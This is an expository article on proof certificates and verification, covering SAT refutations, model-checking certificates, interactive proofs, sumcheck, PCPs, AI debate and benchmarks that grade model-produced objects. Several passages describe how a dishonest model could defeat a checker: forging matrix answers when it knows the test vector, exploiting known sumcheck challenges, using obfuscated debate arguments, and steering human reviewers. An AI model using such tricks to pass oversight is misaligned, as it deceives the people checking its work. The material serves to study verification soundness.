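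In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with n. RUP proofs have the same problem, because each line expands into a modest number of resolution steps. So a solver that logs only RUP clauses can't finish for large n, even on fast hardware.

A stronger proof system can make the refutation short. *Extended resolution* adds to ordinary resolution new variables that abbreviate logical expressions. In 1976 Stephen Cook used it to refute the pigeonhole formulas in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. His proof assumes that n + 1 pigeons have been placed in n holes, then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon left. New variables describe the resulting arrangement of n pigeons in n − 1 holes. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons in one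 hole, which the formula forbids.

DRAT is as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial difference in length, according to Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. Short DRAT proofs of the pigeonhole principle therefore exist, but a solver has to find the right abbreviations to produce them.

Another option is to allow proofs that add up inequalities. If true is 1 and false is 0, the pigeons' clauses require a total of at least n + 1, while the limit of one pigeon per hole keeps the total to at most n. This is the same kind of argument as adding up constraints in a linear program. VeriPB, one of the checkers that SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists for 2026, accepts such proofs. No known proof system gives short refutations of every unsatisfiable formula, and none exists if NP and co-NP differ.

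### The 200-terabyte proof

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains such a triple. Heule and colleagues proved that this is possible for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but impossible for 1 to 7,825.

"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" shows that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) falls entirely in one group, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. For 7,824 the certificate is such a split, which a program can check in a second. For 7,825 the paper uses a formula with one variable per number, giving its group, and two clauses per triple, which prevent its numbers from all being in the same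 group. The problem was divided into a million cases. A solver refuted each one, and a further proof showed that the cases covered every possibility. The whole proof took almost 200 terabytes, although the formula had only 18,944 clauses.

Finding the proof took about 35,000 processor-hours, and checking it took about 16,000. Even compressed, it filled 14 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte description of the case splits instead. Anyone can regenerate the proof from that description, but doing so takes another 13,000 processor-hours before checking can begin.

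The last number has a simple explanation. Swapping the two groups changes nothing, so one can assume that 2,520 is in the first. Every valid split up to 7,824 then puts 5,180 and 5,865 in the first group and 625 and 7,800 in the second. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so 7,825 can't go in either group. This argument is short only because it takes the word "every" for granted. That word is itself a claim that no other kind of split exists. Heule and colleagues leave open whether the theorem has a proof that people could read.

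Later in 2016, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* reported a second check of the theorem, using a checker that its developers had formally proved correct. The proof grew to 389 terabytes with hints, and checking the million cases took 2,608 processor-days. The result still depends on the formula expressing the original question correctly. If the encoding included a triple that isn't Pythagorean, the formula might have no solution even though a valid split existed, and a correct refutation wouldn't reveal the mistake. Heule and colleagues wrote the formula with a 19-line program, which was short enough for people to check by hand.

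### Competitions that require proofs

The SAT competitions have required certificates in their unsatisfiability tracks since 2013. Since 2020 they have also required them from every entrant in the main track, where one invalid certificate disqualifies a solver, according to *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The Hardware Model Checking Competition adopted certificates in 2024.

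*Model checking* decides whether a system, such as a computer circuit, can ever reach a forbidden state. If it can, the certificate is a sequence of inputs that leads there, and the checker simulates it. If it can't, the certificate has to cover runs of any length. Imagine a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, returning to 0 after 6 because it keeps only three binary digits. To prove that it never reaches 5, the prover supplies the stronger property "the number is even". The checker confirms three things:

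- 0 is even.
- Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, including when the counter wraps around.
- 5 is not even.

Such a property is an *inductive invariant*. "The number is not 5" doesn't work by itself, because 3 satisfies it and the next number after 3 is 5.

In the competition, the certificate for a safe circuit is a second circuit containing a property like this, and the checker turns the conditions into five formulas that must all be unsatisfiable. Froleyks and colleagues found that certificates were usually compact, averaging 1.74 times the size of the original circuit. For the winning program, rIC3, checking added 34% to the time spent on the problems it solved. Of 1,536 certificates from all entrants, 44 were wrong. Eight of these were meant to show failures in circuits that other programs had proved safe.

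Checking these certificates can be hard because the checker needs a SAT solver for the five formulas. *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking* (Froleyks, Yu and Biere) describes a case in which rIC3 solved the original problem in 0.64 seconds, but MiniSat, an older SAT solver, couldn't finish checking the certificate in ten hours. Kissat, a newer solver, checked all 1,492 valid certificates within that limit. The user also has to trust the SAT solver, unless it writes proofs of its own.

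The 2025 competition counted answers only if their certificates passed. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) report in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* that super-prove, an earlier winner included for comparison, called 167 circuits safe in one track. None of those answers counted, because super-prove supplied no certificates. Across the tracks for circuits described bit by bit, solving took 900 hours and certification took 33 hours, about 4% as long. This figure is not comparable with rIC3's 34%, because the 900 hours include time spent on unsolved problems.

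### When the proof is too large to send

Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) report in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that the largest certificates at recent SAT competitions have approached a terabyte. A user who sends a formula to a powerful remote solver might be unable to store the proof on a laptop, let alone check it. *Interactive certification* replaces the written proof with an exchange in which the user's program asks the solver randomly chosen questions, and a false claim has only a tiny chance of being accepted.

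Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) built a model checker of this kind and describe it in *iSMC*. They tested it on 53 problems that it could finish within 15 minutes. The verifier never took more than 3.6 seconds, and the chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about 1 in 4 million. But on average, iSMC took 5.84 times as long to solve a problem as NuSMV, an established program that offers no certification.

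iSMC's verifier still reads a log of the solver's operations, which can become exponentially long in the worst case, though it is usually much shorter than the computation itself. A memory-saving version of the protocol also assumes that the solver forgets each question before answering the next. Czerner and colleagues consider this reasonable for a solver that may be faulty but isn't trying to deceive, so that version offers less protection against a prover trained to get its answers accepted.

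### When a language model answers "impossible"

Suppose a user gives a language model the four clauses from the start of this section and asks for values that satisfy them. If the model answers only "impossible", it is right but gives the user nothing to check. Adding that it tried many combinations wouldn't help, since failed attempts don't rule out the untried ones. If the model also supplies the clause a and the empty clause, the user can confirm the answer in two short steps.

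The SAT competition's rules allow a solver to answer "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". Without a refutation, a user should treat a model's "impossible" as "unknown", though benchmarks may score it differently. For a larger problem, such as a staff timetable with hundreds of constraints, the model can translate the constraints into a formula and run a SAT solver that logs a proof, instead of writing the refutation itself. The user then has to check both the proof and the translation, because one invented constraint could make a workable timetable look impossible.

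## Random and interactive checks

The certificates described so far are fixed pieces of data, and the checker reads all of them. A checker that makes random choices can often read much less, if the user accepts a small, known chance of error. Sometimes it needs no certificate, as with the hash-based check for sorting.

Suppose a user asks a model to multiply two matrices. A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The model claims that the product is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry is wrong, because 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The user could discover this by repeating the multiplication, but for large matrices a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 is much cheaper. The user picks a random vector r whose entries are all 0 or 1, then compares A(Br) with Cr. If C really is the product, the two always match. For the wrong C, two of the four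 possible vectors expose the error:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

If C is not the product AB, then A(Br) and Cr differ for at least half of the vectors r with entries 0 or 1, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose C has a wrong entry in row j and column k. If the other entries of r stay fixed, switching the kth from 0 to 1 changes row j of A(Br) by the correct value and row j of Cr by the wrong one, so A(Br) and Cr must differ before the switch, after it, or both.

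Each repetition with a fresh vector halves the chance of missing an error. A wrong product passes ten tests with probability at most 1 in 1,024, and twenty with probability below one in a million. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications, whereas twenty tests take about 20 million, plus some additions.

The user must choose r after the model has submitted its answer. If r = (1, 1) were available to the model beforehand, the model could submit the rows (19, 22) and (44, 49). This answer would pass because 44 + 49 = 93, even though both entries in the second row are wrong.

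### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, the prover and the verifier exchange several messages, instead of the prover sending just one as in Freivalds' test, and the verifier's questions can depend on random choices. Two groups of researchers introduced the idea in 1985. Completeness and soundness are still required, as they are for certificates, but both now allow for chance. An honest prover may occasionally fail to prove a true claim, and no prover, whatever its strategy and computing power, can get a false claim accepted with more than a small stated probability.

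*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a claim that something doesn't exist. The squares of 1 to 6 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1 when divided by 7, so no square leaves the remainder 3. To test that claim, the verifier secretly picks a number r from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. It sends the prover the remainder of r² if the coin lands heads, and the remainder of 3r² if it lands tails. The prover must say how the coin landed. Since 3r² never has the same remainder as a square, a prover who can recognise the remainders of squares is always right.

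Now suppose the prover falsely claims that no square leaves the remainder 2. Because 3² = 9 leaves 2, the number 2r² has the same remainder as (3r)², which is another random square. The prover therefore can't learn the coin flip from the message and has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

With 7 as the divisor, the verifier could check the claim by listing the squares. For a very large divisor with unknown factors, nobody knows a fast general way for the verifier to check such a claim alone, but the exchange is still short.

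### The sumcheck protocol

The most useful interactive proof, *sumcheck*, dates from 1990. It lets a verifier confirm the sum of a polynomial over all 0/1 values of its variables without adding up the terms. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, which means that only remainders on division by 101 count. Take

g(x, y) = x + 2xy.

Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4. The protocol confirms this as follows:

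1. The prover claims that the sum is 4.
2. The prover sends the polynomial 4X, which should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed.
3. The verifier sends a random number, 5. Since 4 × 5 = 20, the prover is now committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
4. The prover sends 5 + 10Y, which should equal g(5, Y). The verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20.
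5. The verifier sends another random number, 7. Since 5 + 10 × 7 = 75, the claim is now that g(5, 7) = 75.
6. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75 and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a sum of 5. The correct polynomial, 4X, would fail the check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover has to send another one, such as 5X, whose values add up to 5. At the challenge 5, this polynomial gives 25 instead of the correct 20. The prover then needs a second polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 25, such as 5 + 15Y. At the challenge 7, that polynomial gives 110, which is 9 modulo 101, but the verifier computes 75 and rejects the claim.

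The prover escapes only if a challenge lands where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different straight-line polynomials agree at no more than one of the 101 points, so each round gives the prover at most one lucky number. The total chance of error is at most 2/101, or about 2%. In general, two different polynomials of degree d or less agree on at most d points modulo a prime p. If the variables of g have degrees d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, the bound is

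(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / p.

The user can make the chance of error as small as they like by choosing a larger prime. With a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance in the example is below one in 10¹⁸.

Here too, each challenge must come after the message it tests. A prover who knew that the first challenge would be 5 could send 23 + 60X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 83, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101, so the false claim that the sum is 5 would pass the first test. Its value at 5 is 323, or 20 modulo 101, which is the correct value, so the prover could answer truthfully from then on.

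When g has 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 short rounds and one evaluation of g. The protocol saves no work when there are only two variables.

Sumcheck can also prove that a logical formula has no solution. The clause (a ∨ b) becomes the expression 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Multiplying the expressions for all the clauses gives a polynomial whose sum over all assignments of 0 and 1 is the number of satisfying assignments. For the formula (a ∨ b), (a ∨ ¬b), (¬a ∨ c), the sum is 2, because a and c must be true and b can be either. Adding the clause (¬a ∨ ¬c) brings the sum to 0. Now a appears in four clauses and b and c in two each, so the chance of accepting a false sum is at most 8/p. The prime p should exceed the number of possible assignments, since otherwise a nonzero count could be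 a multiple of p and leave remainder 0.

Every unsatisfiable formula therefore has a short interactive proof, whereas short written refutations exist for all of them only if NP equals co-NP. Wang notes, however, that an honest prover in sumcheck may need more than polynomial time, because it has to add up all the terms that the verifier avoids adding.

### What interactive proofs can cover

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes/no questions with interactive proofs that an efficient verifier can check. PSPACE is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, and also includes questions such as which player can force a win from a given Hex position on a board of any size. The proof that every PSPACE question is in IP builds on sumcheck. Every IP question is also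 in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation, one at a time, and calculate the best prover's chance of success.

The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real model has. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore uses *doubly efficient* proofs, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

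The best-known construction, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, dates from 2008. It treats a computation as a circuit arranged in layers and uses sumcheck to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer below. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier can check directly. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the total number of operations. The verifier therefore saves the most work on computations that do many things in parallel. If each step depends on the one before, there are about as many layers as operations, and the verifier saves little.

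### Why spot checks fail

Checking a few randomly chosen parts of an answer can miss a single error. Suppose a model proposes a timetable that must meet 20 requirements, and it violates one of them. A random draw finds the violation with probability 1/20, so n draws with replacement miss it with probability (19/20)ⁿ. To find it with 95% probability, the user needs 59 draws, almost three times as many checks as testing every requirement once. Without repeats, the user must still check 19 of the 20.

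Random checking doesn't become more efficient for larger answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a ten-session conference schedule with 100 requirements: one per session for speaker and room availability, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a flawed one below 5%.

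Freivalds' test works because it combines entries instead of sampling them. If a single entry out of a million is wrong, each test has at least a one-in-two chance of detecting it, while checking one entry at random has a one-in-a-million chance.

*Probabilistically checkable proofs* (PCPs) apply the same idea to proofs in general. They re-encode a proof so that any error affects a large part of it. For example, a list of twenty digits can record whether the timetable meets each requirement, with 1 for met and 0 for violated. Exactly one polynomial modulo 101 of degree at most 19 takes these values at the points 1 to 20. Its values at all 101 points form a longer version of the list. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most 19 points, so changing one digit in the original list changes at least 82 of the 101 values. Comparing the two longer lists at one random point therefore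 reveals a difference with probability at least 81%.

The encoding alone proves nothing, because a dishonest prover could encode a list of twenty 1s. A PCP therefore also encodes the supporting evidence. The verifier reads the text at a few random places to test whether it is close to a proper encoding and whether the encoded evidence obeys the rules. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that every true claim in NP has such a proof of polynomial length, and that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time.

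This works only if the prover can't alter the proof after learning which bits the verifier will read. Joe Kilian solved this in 1992 with a *hash tree*. The prover computes short fingerprints of the pieces of the proof, then fingerprints of pairs of fingerprints, until only one remains, and sends that final fingerprint to the verifier. When the verifier requests a piece, the prover sends it along with the fingerprints that link it to the final one. To change a piece unnoticed, the prover would have to find two texts with the same fingerprint, which is infeasible for a good hash function.

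This guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power, so cryptographers call such a protocol an *argument* instead of a proof. SNARKs, related systems in which the prover sends a single message, are widely used. Some are zero-knowledge, which means they also keep the certificate secret.

### Questions that depend on people or outside data

These methods all require a question with a complete mathematical description, which some tasks lack. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract, where only an expert can say whether each passage is correct. Other answers depend on a huge collection of data, such as the web. In both cases the verifier can consult an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings are hidden. The aim is to check the model's answer with far fewer questions to the oracle than working out the answer would take.

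This is difficult because, in the last step of sumcheck, the verifier evaluates g at (5, 7), although x and y originally stood for 0 or 1. A formula has a value there, but an expert who answers yes-or-no questions about a contract can't say what the answer would be if one of the facts were 5.

A result *relativizes* if it still holds when the prover and the verifier can both consult any oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and in 2025 Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover protocol can efficiently cover all computations with an oracle. For example, the oracle might be an expert who judges each clause of a 1,000-clause contract, which is acceptable only if every clause is. One bad clause reverses the answer, and if the expert's judgements follow no pattern, those on the other clauses don't help the verifier find it. The verifier can then only use spot checks and has to ask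 about almost every clause.

### Debate between two provers

A second prover can solve this problem. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge. If the first model claims that all 1,000 clauses are acceptable, the second can point to clause 614, and the judge needs to read only that clause. For more complicated claims, the first model splits its argument into parts and the second picks the part it disputes. They repeat this until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to settle. With optimal play, debate can also decide every question in PSPACE, and this result does relativize.

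However, according to Chen and colleagues, debate requires two models with suitable incentives and equal abilities, and one of them has to be truthful. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, so that training rewards honesty. If both models miss the bad clause, or both gain from hiding it, the judge never learns of it. By contrast, the soundness of a single-prover proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about the prover.

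Even an honest and capable opponent can lose to an *obfuscated argument*. Suppose the first model claims that a 300-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. The model divides this into 1,000 smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. The second model can run a fast test which shows that the number is composite, so one of the smaller claims must be false. But it would have to find a factor to identify which one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that such arguments have also appeared in experiments without anyone planning them.

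In their protocol, the second model estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. The first model must choose a part and label its estimate too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the second model could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If the first model can't locate the factor either, it can't find an estimate that is noticeably wrong, and the second model wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

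However, the protocol also rejects some correct arguments, because it accepts an argument only if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. The argument with 1,000 ranges fails this condition, since a 0.1% doubt about each range is compatible with a factor lying in one of them. The protocol would reject this argument even for a prime number, and the first model would need a better one, such as a Pratt certificate. An earlier version of the paper defined the condition incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors.

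Experiments have given debate some support. Zhang and colleagues cite three studies in which human or model judges were more accurate when they followed a debate than when they questioned a single model that had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

### Which questions one prover can still cover

The impossibility result rules out a protocol that works for every computation with an oracle, but protocols can still exist for special cases, and Chen and colleagues found two such cases.

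In the first, the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. The simplest of their protocols has three steps:

1. The prover carries out the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to the list with a hash tree.
2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation gives the claimed result if the answers on the list are right.
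3. The verifier picks random entries from the list and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

If more than a share ε of the answers are false, the random entries will probably include one of them. If no more than ε are false, robustness guarantees that the result is still correct. When ε = 5% and more than 5% of the answers are false, 59 random entries will include a false one with more than 95% probability. The calculation is the same as for the timetable, but 59 questions are now enough for a list of any length.

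This protocol assumes the prover can't break the hash function. Another version withstands provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work grows with the number of questions on the list. This version also needs more questions when later ones depend on earlier answers.

Robustness is a demanding condition that the contract with 1,000 clauses doesn't meet, because one changed answer reverses the result. Chen and colleagues suggest that repetition could make many tasks robust, for instance by taking the majority answer from several people. That protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its false answers on one clause. With five people per clause, changing three of the 5,000 answers can make a bad clause appear acceptable. Asking whether at least 90% of the clauses are acceptable is more robust if the true share is 97%, but not if it is 89%. That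 question also doesn't help a client who could be ruined by a single clause.

In the second case, the oracle itself is a polynomial of low degree, and the computation needn't be robust. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers, and shows that they lead to the claimed result. The verifier then picks a random point u and asks the oracle one question, to test whether

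F(u) = O(G(u)),

where O is the oracle. As in sumcheck, two different polynomials of low degree rarely agree at a random point, so a single question suffices. Any database can be turned into such a polynomial, but the verifier must be able to query it at points that match no entry in the original data. Somebody trustworthy would have to compute those values. An expert's judgement has no such values unless it happens to follow a polynomial, though Chen and colleagues regard the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

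The paper doesn't test the protocols in practice, and it leaves open which real tasks are robust enough. The verifier also has to know which computation the prover should carry out, so the protocols don't cover tasks that people don't know how to do at all.

### When the checker makes mistakes

In the protocols above, the verifier always carries out its checks correctly. People don't. Zhang and colleagues analyse a review in which a person questions a model about a fixed claim and may make mistakes. They describe each check with three numbers:

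- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2.
- c is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply, such as the right records.

A false claim fails a check with probability at least c(1 − q), so it passes with probability at most

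1 − c(1 − q).

This bound assumes the worst case, in which every check the person gets wrong ends in a pass. The review starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by the bound after each pass. It accepts the claim once the score reaches a set target and rejects it at the first failure or when the permitted rounds run out. If the target is 20, the first error bound is that the review accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/20, whatever the model says and however it adapts to the person's questions. The second error bound is that, if an error-free review needs K rounds to reach the target, the review accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over those rounds.

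Additional rounds improve the first bound but weaken the second, since each one gives a true claim another chance to fail. In Freivalds' test, if the person checking is right 90% of the time and the model always replies adequately, a false product passes each round with probability at most 0.55, so the score reaches 20 only after six passes. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. A flawless checker would need only five passes and would accept every correct product.

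Even with more reliable people, the range of suitable numbers of checks can be narrow. In an example with 20 × 20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues assume that the person is right about 99% of the time and that the model replies adequately 99% of the time. They want to accept at most 5% of false products and at least 90% of correct ones. Four checks are too few, because they only guarantee accepting at most 6.5% of false products. Five checks meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of false products and at least 91.1% of correct ones. With six or more, the guaranteed acceptance rate for correct products falls below 90%.

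They also compare these five checks with multiplying the matrices directly. Direct multiplication would be exact if done correctly, but they assume that the person succeeds only 93.8% of the time, so it misses the 5% target. If they halve the mental effort assumed for direct multiplication, it meets both targets too. The comparison therefore depends on assumed figures, which nobody has measured for real reviewers.

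People also tend to follow up on whatever looks suspicious, and a model can steer them towards harmless details. The guarantee still holds if the reviewer makes a random check with a fixed probability in each round and counts only the evidence that the random checks justify. For the conference schedule with 100 requirements, a one-in-five chance of a random check in each round raises the number of passed checks needed from 332 to 1,663, so checking all 100 requirements once is far more practical.

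Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second model replaced the person. One model answered multiple-choice questions, and the other challenged its reasoning before accepting or rejecting the answer. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam are harder.

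| Questions | Answering model / checking model | Wrong first answers accepted | Correct first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
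| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was correct for the first two pairs. The Gemini model gave too few wrong answers for a reliable comparison. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so its acceptance wasn't a useful sign. The GPT-5.5 pair did better, but the checking model still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. These results show that a reviewer can accept many wrong answers when it relies on conversation without checks of known strength. They don't test the two error bounds, because the checking models chose their own challenges and didn't use the evidence score.

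In another test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet deliberately defended a wrong answer to each question. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 answers. When Sonnet also had instructions to stay convincing and knew that the checker was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, though the difference could be due to chance. The test covered only two ways of misleading a checker, whereas a soundness bound has to hold for all of them.

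## Grading models by the objects they produce

Developers test models on thousands of questions, so they need to grade answers automatically. One way is to ask for an object that a program can check, such as a timetable or a network with certain properties. The object is a certificate that a solution exists, and the program can check it without a stored answer.

A Golomb ruler makes a simple example. It is a set of marks at whole-number positions, placed so that no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. Suppose the question asks for four marks between 0 and 6. Grading takes four steps:

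1. *Generate an instance.* A program picks the number of marks and the length, here 4 and 6, and inserts them into a question in ordinary language.
2. *Parse the answer.* The model replies "0, 1, 4, 6", perhaps after pages of reasoning. The grader extracts the four numbers and ignores the rest.
3. *Test every constraint.* The reply contains four different whole numbers between 0 and 6. The distances between them are 1, 4, 6, 3, 5 and 2, which all differ.
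4. *Accept any object that passes.* The mirror image 0, 2, 5, 6 passes as well.

Step 3 must cover the whole question. If the grader forgot to test the range, the easier answer 0, 1, 4, 9 would pass.

An answer key that stored only 0, 1, 4, 6 would reject its mirror image, 0, 2, 5, 6, which is also valid. A key for the question "Does such a ruler exist?" would avoid that problem, but a model could get the point by guessing yes or no. Guessing a valid ruler is harder, because only 2 of the 35 ways to choose four positions from 0 to 6 work, and the share is usually far smaller in larger problems. Another model acting as judge could recognise the mirror image as correct, but judges make mistakes. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the checking models accepted about a third of the wrong answers to the hardest questions.

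*MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with an olympiad problem from 2022. An n × n board contains the numbers from 1 to n². An "uphill path" starts at a number smaller than all its neighbours and moves to a larger adjacent number at each step. The problem asks for the smallest possible number of uphill paths, which is 2n(n − 1) + 1. The Omni-MATH benchmark accepts this formula as the answer. MathConstruct instead sets n = 4 and asks for a board with exactly 25 uphill paths, so a model that has memorised the formula still has to find the board.

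### Competition problems and generated problems

Balunović and colleagues built MathConstruct by reading about 3,500 problems from 20 mathematics competitions and keeping 126. They wrote a checking program for each problem and, where possible, let the numbers in the question vary, which gave 475 instances. They tested 14 models available in early 2025. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 53.8% of instances on average, but it solved every variation of only 34.9% of the problems. A person who knows the general method can usually solve all the variations, so the gap suggests that the model often found an object without such a method, although longer answers also leave more room for mistakes.

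An object often settles only part of the original competition problem. A board with 25 uphill paths shows that the minimum is at most 25, but not that every board has at least 25. In 17 of the problems, the original task was to prove that infinitely many objects of some kind exist. MathConstruct instead requires a fixed number of examples, which can't prove that there are infinitely many.

The checking programs can also contain mistakes. Balunović and colleagues confirmed that each program accepts a known solution and tried to test it on wrong solutions, but they admit that covering every way of being wrong is hard.

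Other benchmarks generate their problems from scratch. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, or NPPC (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses 25 NP-complete problems. These are the hardest problems in NP, meaning that every other problem in NP translates efficiently into each of them. Each problem has a function that generates instances and another that verifies solutions. Yang and colleagues ask for the solution itself because a model could guess a yes-or-no answer, and they generate only instances that have a solution. For satisfiability, a generator can guarantee a solution by choosing an assignment first and then writing clauses that the assignment satisfies.

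NPPC has ten levels of difficulty, with 90 instances of each problem per level. Yang and colleagues ran ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on 12 of the problems, without tools. At the hardest level, nearly all scores fell to around 10% or lower, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet still solved more than half the instances of one problem. The low scores are partly by design, because Yang and colleagues had used model scores to calibrate the levels so that the success rate at the hardest one would be under 10%.

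Telling a model that a solution exists doesn't help it pass the check. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to find a short string containing every string in a given set. It wrote in its trace that some of them might be missing from its answer and that a solution must exist, then guessed. To catch a wrong guess, the checker only has to look for missing strings.

### MathConstraint and the witness gap

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes problems that have no solution. The benchmark contains 329 instances of 39 problem types, including Golomb rulers, graph colouring, Latin squares and scheduling. For each instance, the model must either supply a valid object or answer that none exists. A solver determined beforehand that 228 of the instances have a solution and 101 don't. Pati and colleagues dropped any instance that took the solver more than an hour. They also kept only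 instances that at least one of six leading models failed, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random sample.

To check an object, the grader adds its values to the original constraints and runs a solver on the result. This accepts any valid solution, including ones the reference solver never found. For network problems, Pati and colleagues had to bypass a filter that keeps only one labelling of each network. The filter saves time in a search, but it rejected valid networks whose points were labelled differently.

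Each of the 12 models answered every question twice, once without tools and once with up to eight rounds of running Python code in an environment that included SAT solvers. The table's fourth column splits the accepted answers into valid objects and bare "no solution" answers. These counts follow from the separate accuracy figures that Pati and colleagues give for solvable and unsolvable instances.

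| Model | Right about solvability, no tools | Accepted, no tools | Valid objects + "no solution" answers | Accepted, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% | 142 + 78 | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.8% | 58.1% | 97 + 94 | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 51.7% | 105 + 65 | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 72.3% | 47.4% | 99 + 57 | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 42.6% | 102 + 38 | 77.5% |
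| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.2% | 39.5% | 92 + 38 | 41.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.7% | 39.5% | 34 + 96 | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.9% | 35.9% | 82 + 36 | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4% | 34.0% | 66 + 46 | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 24.9% | 41 + 41 | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 18.5% | 44 + 17 | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.9% | 8.5% | 3 + 25 | 31.9% |

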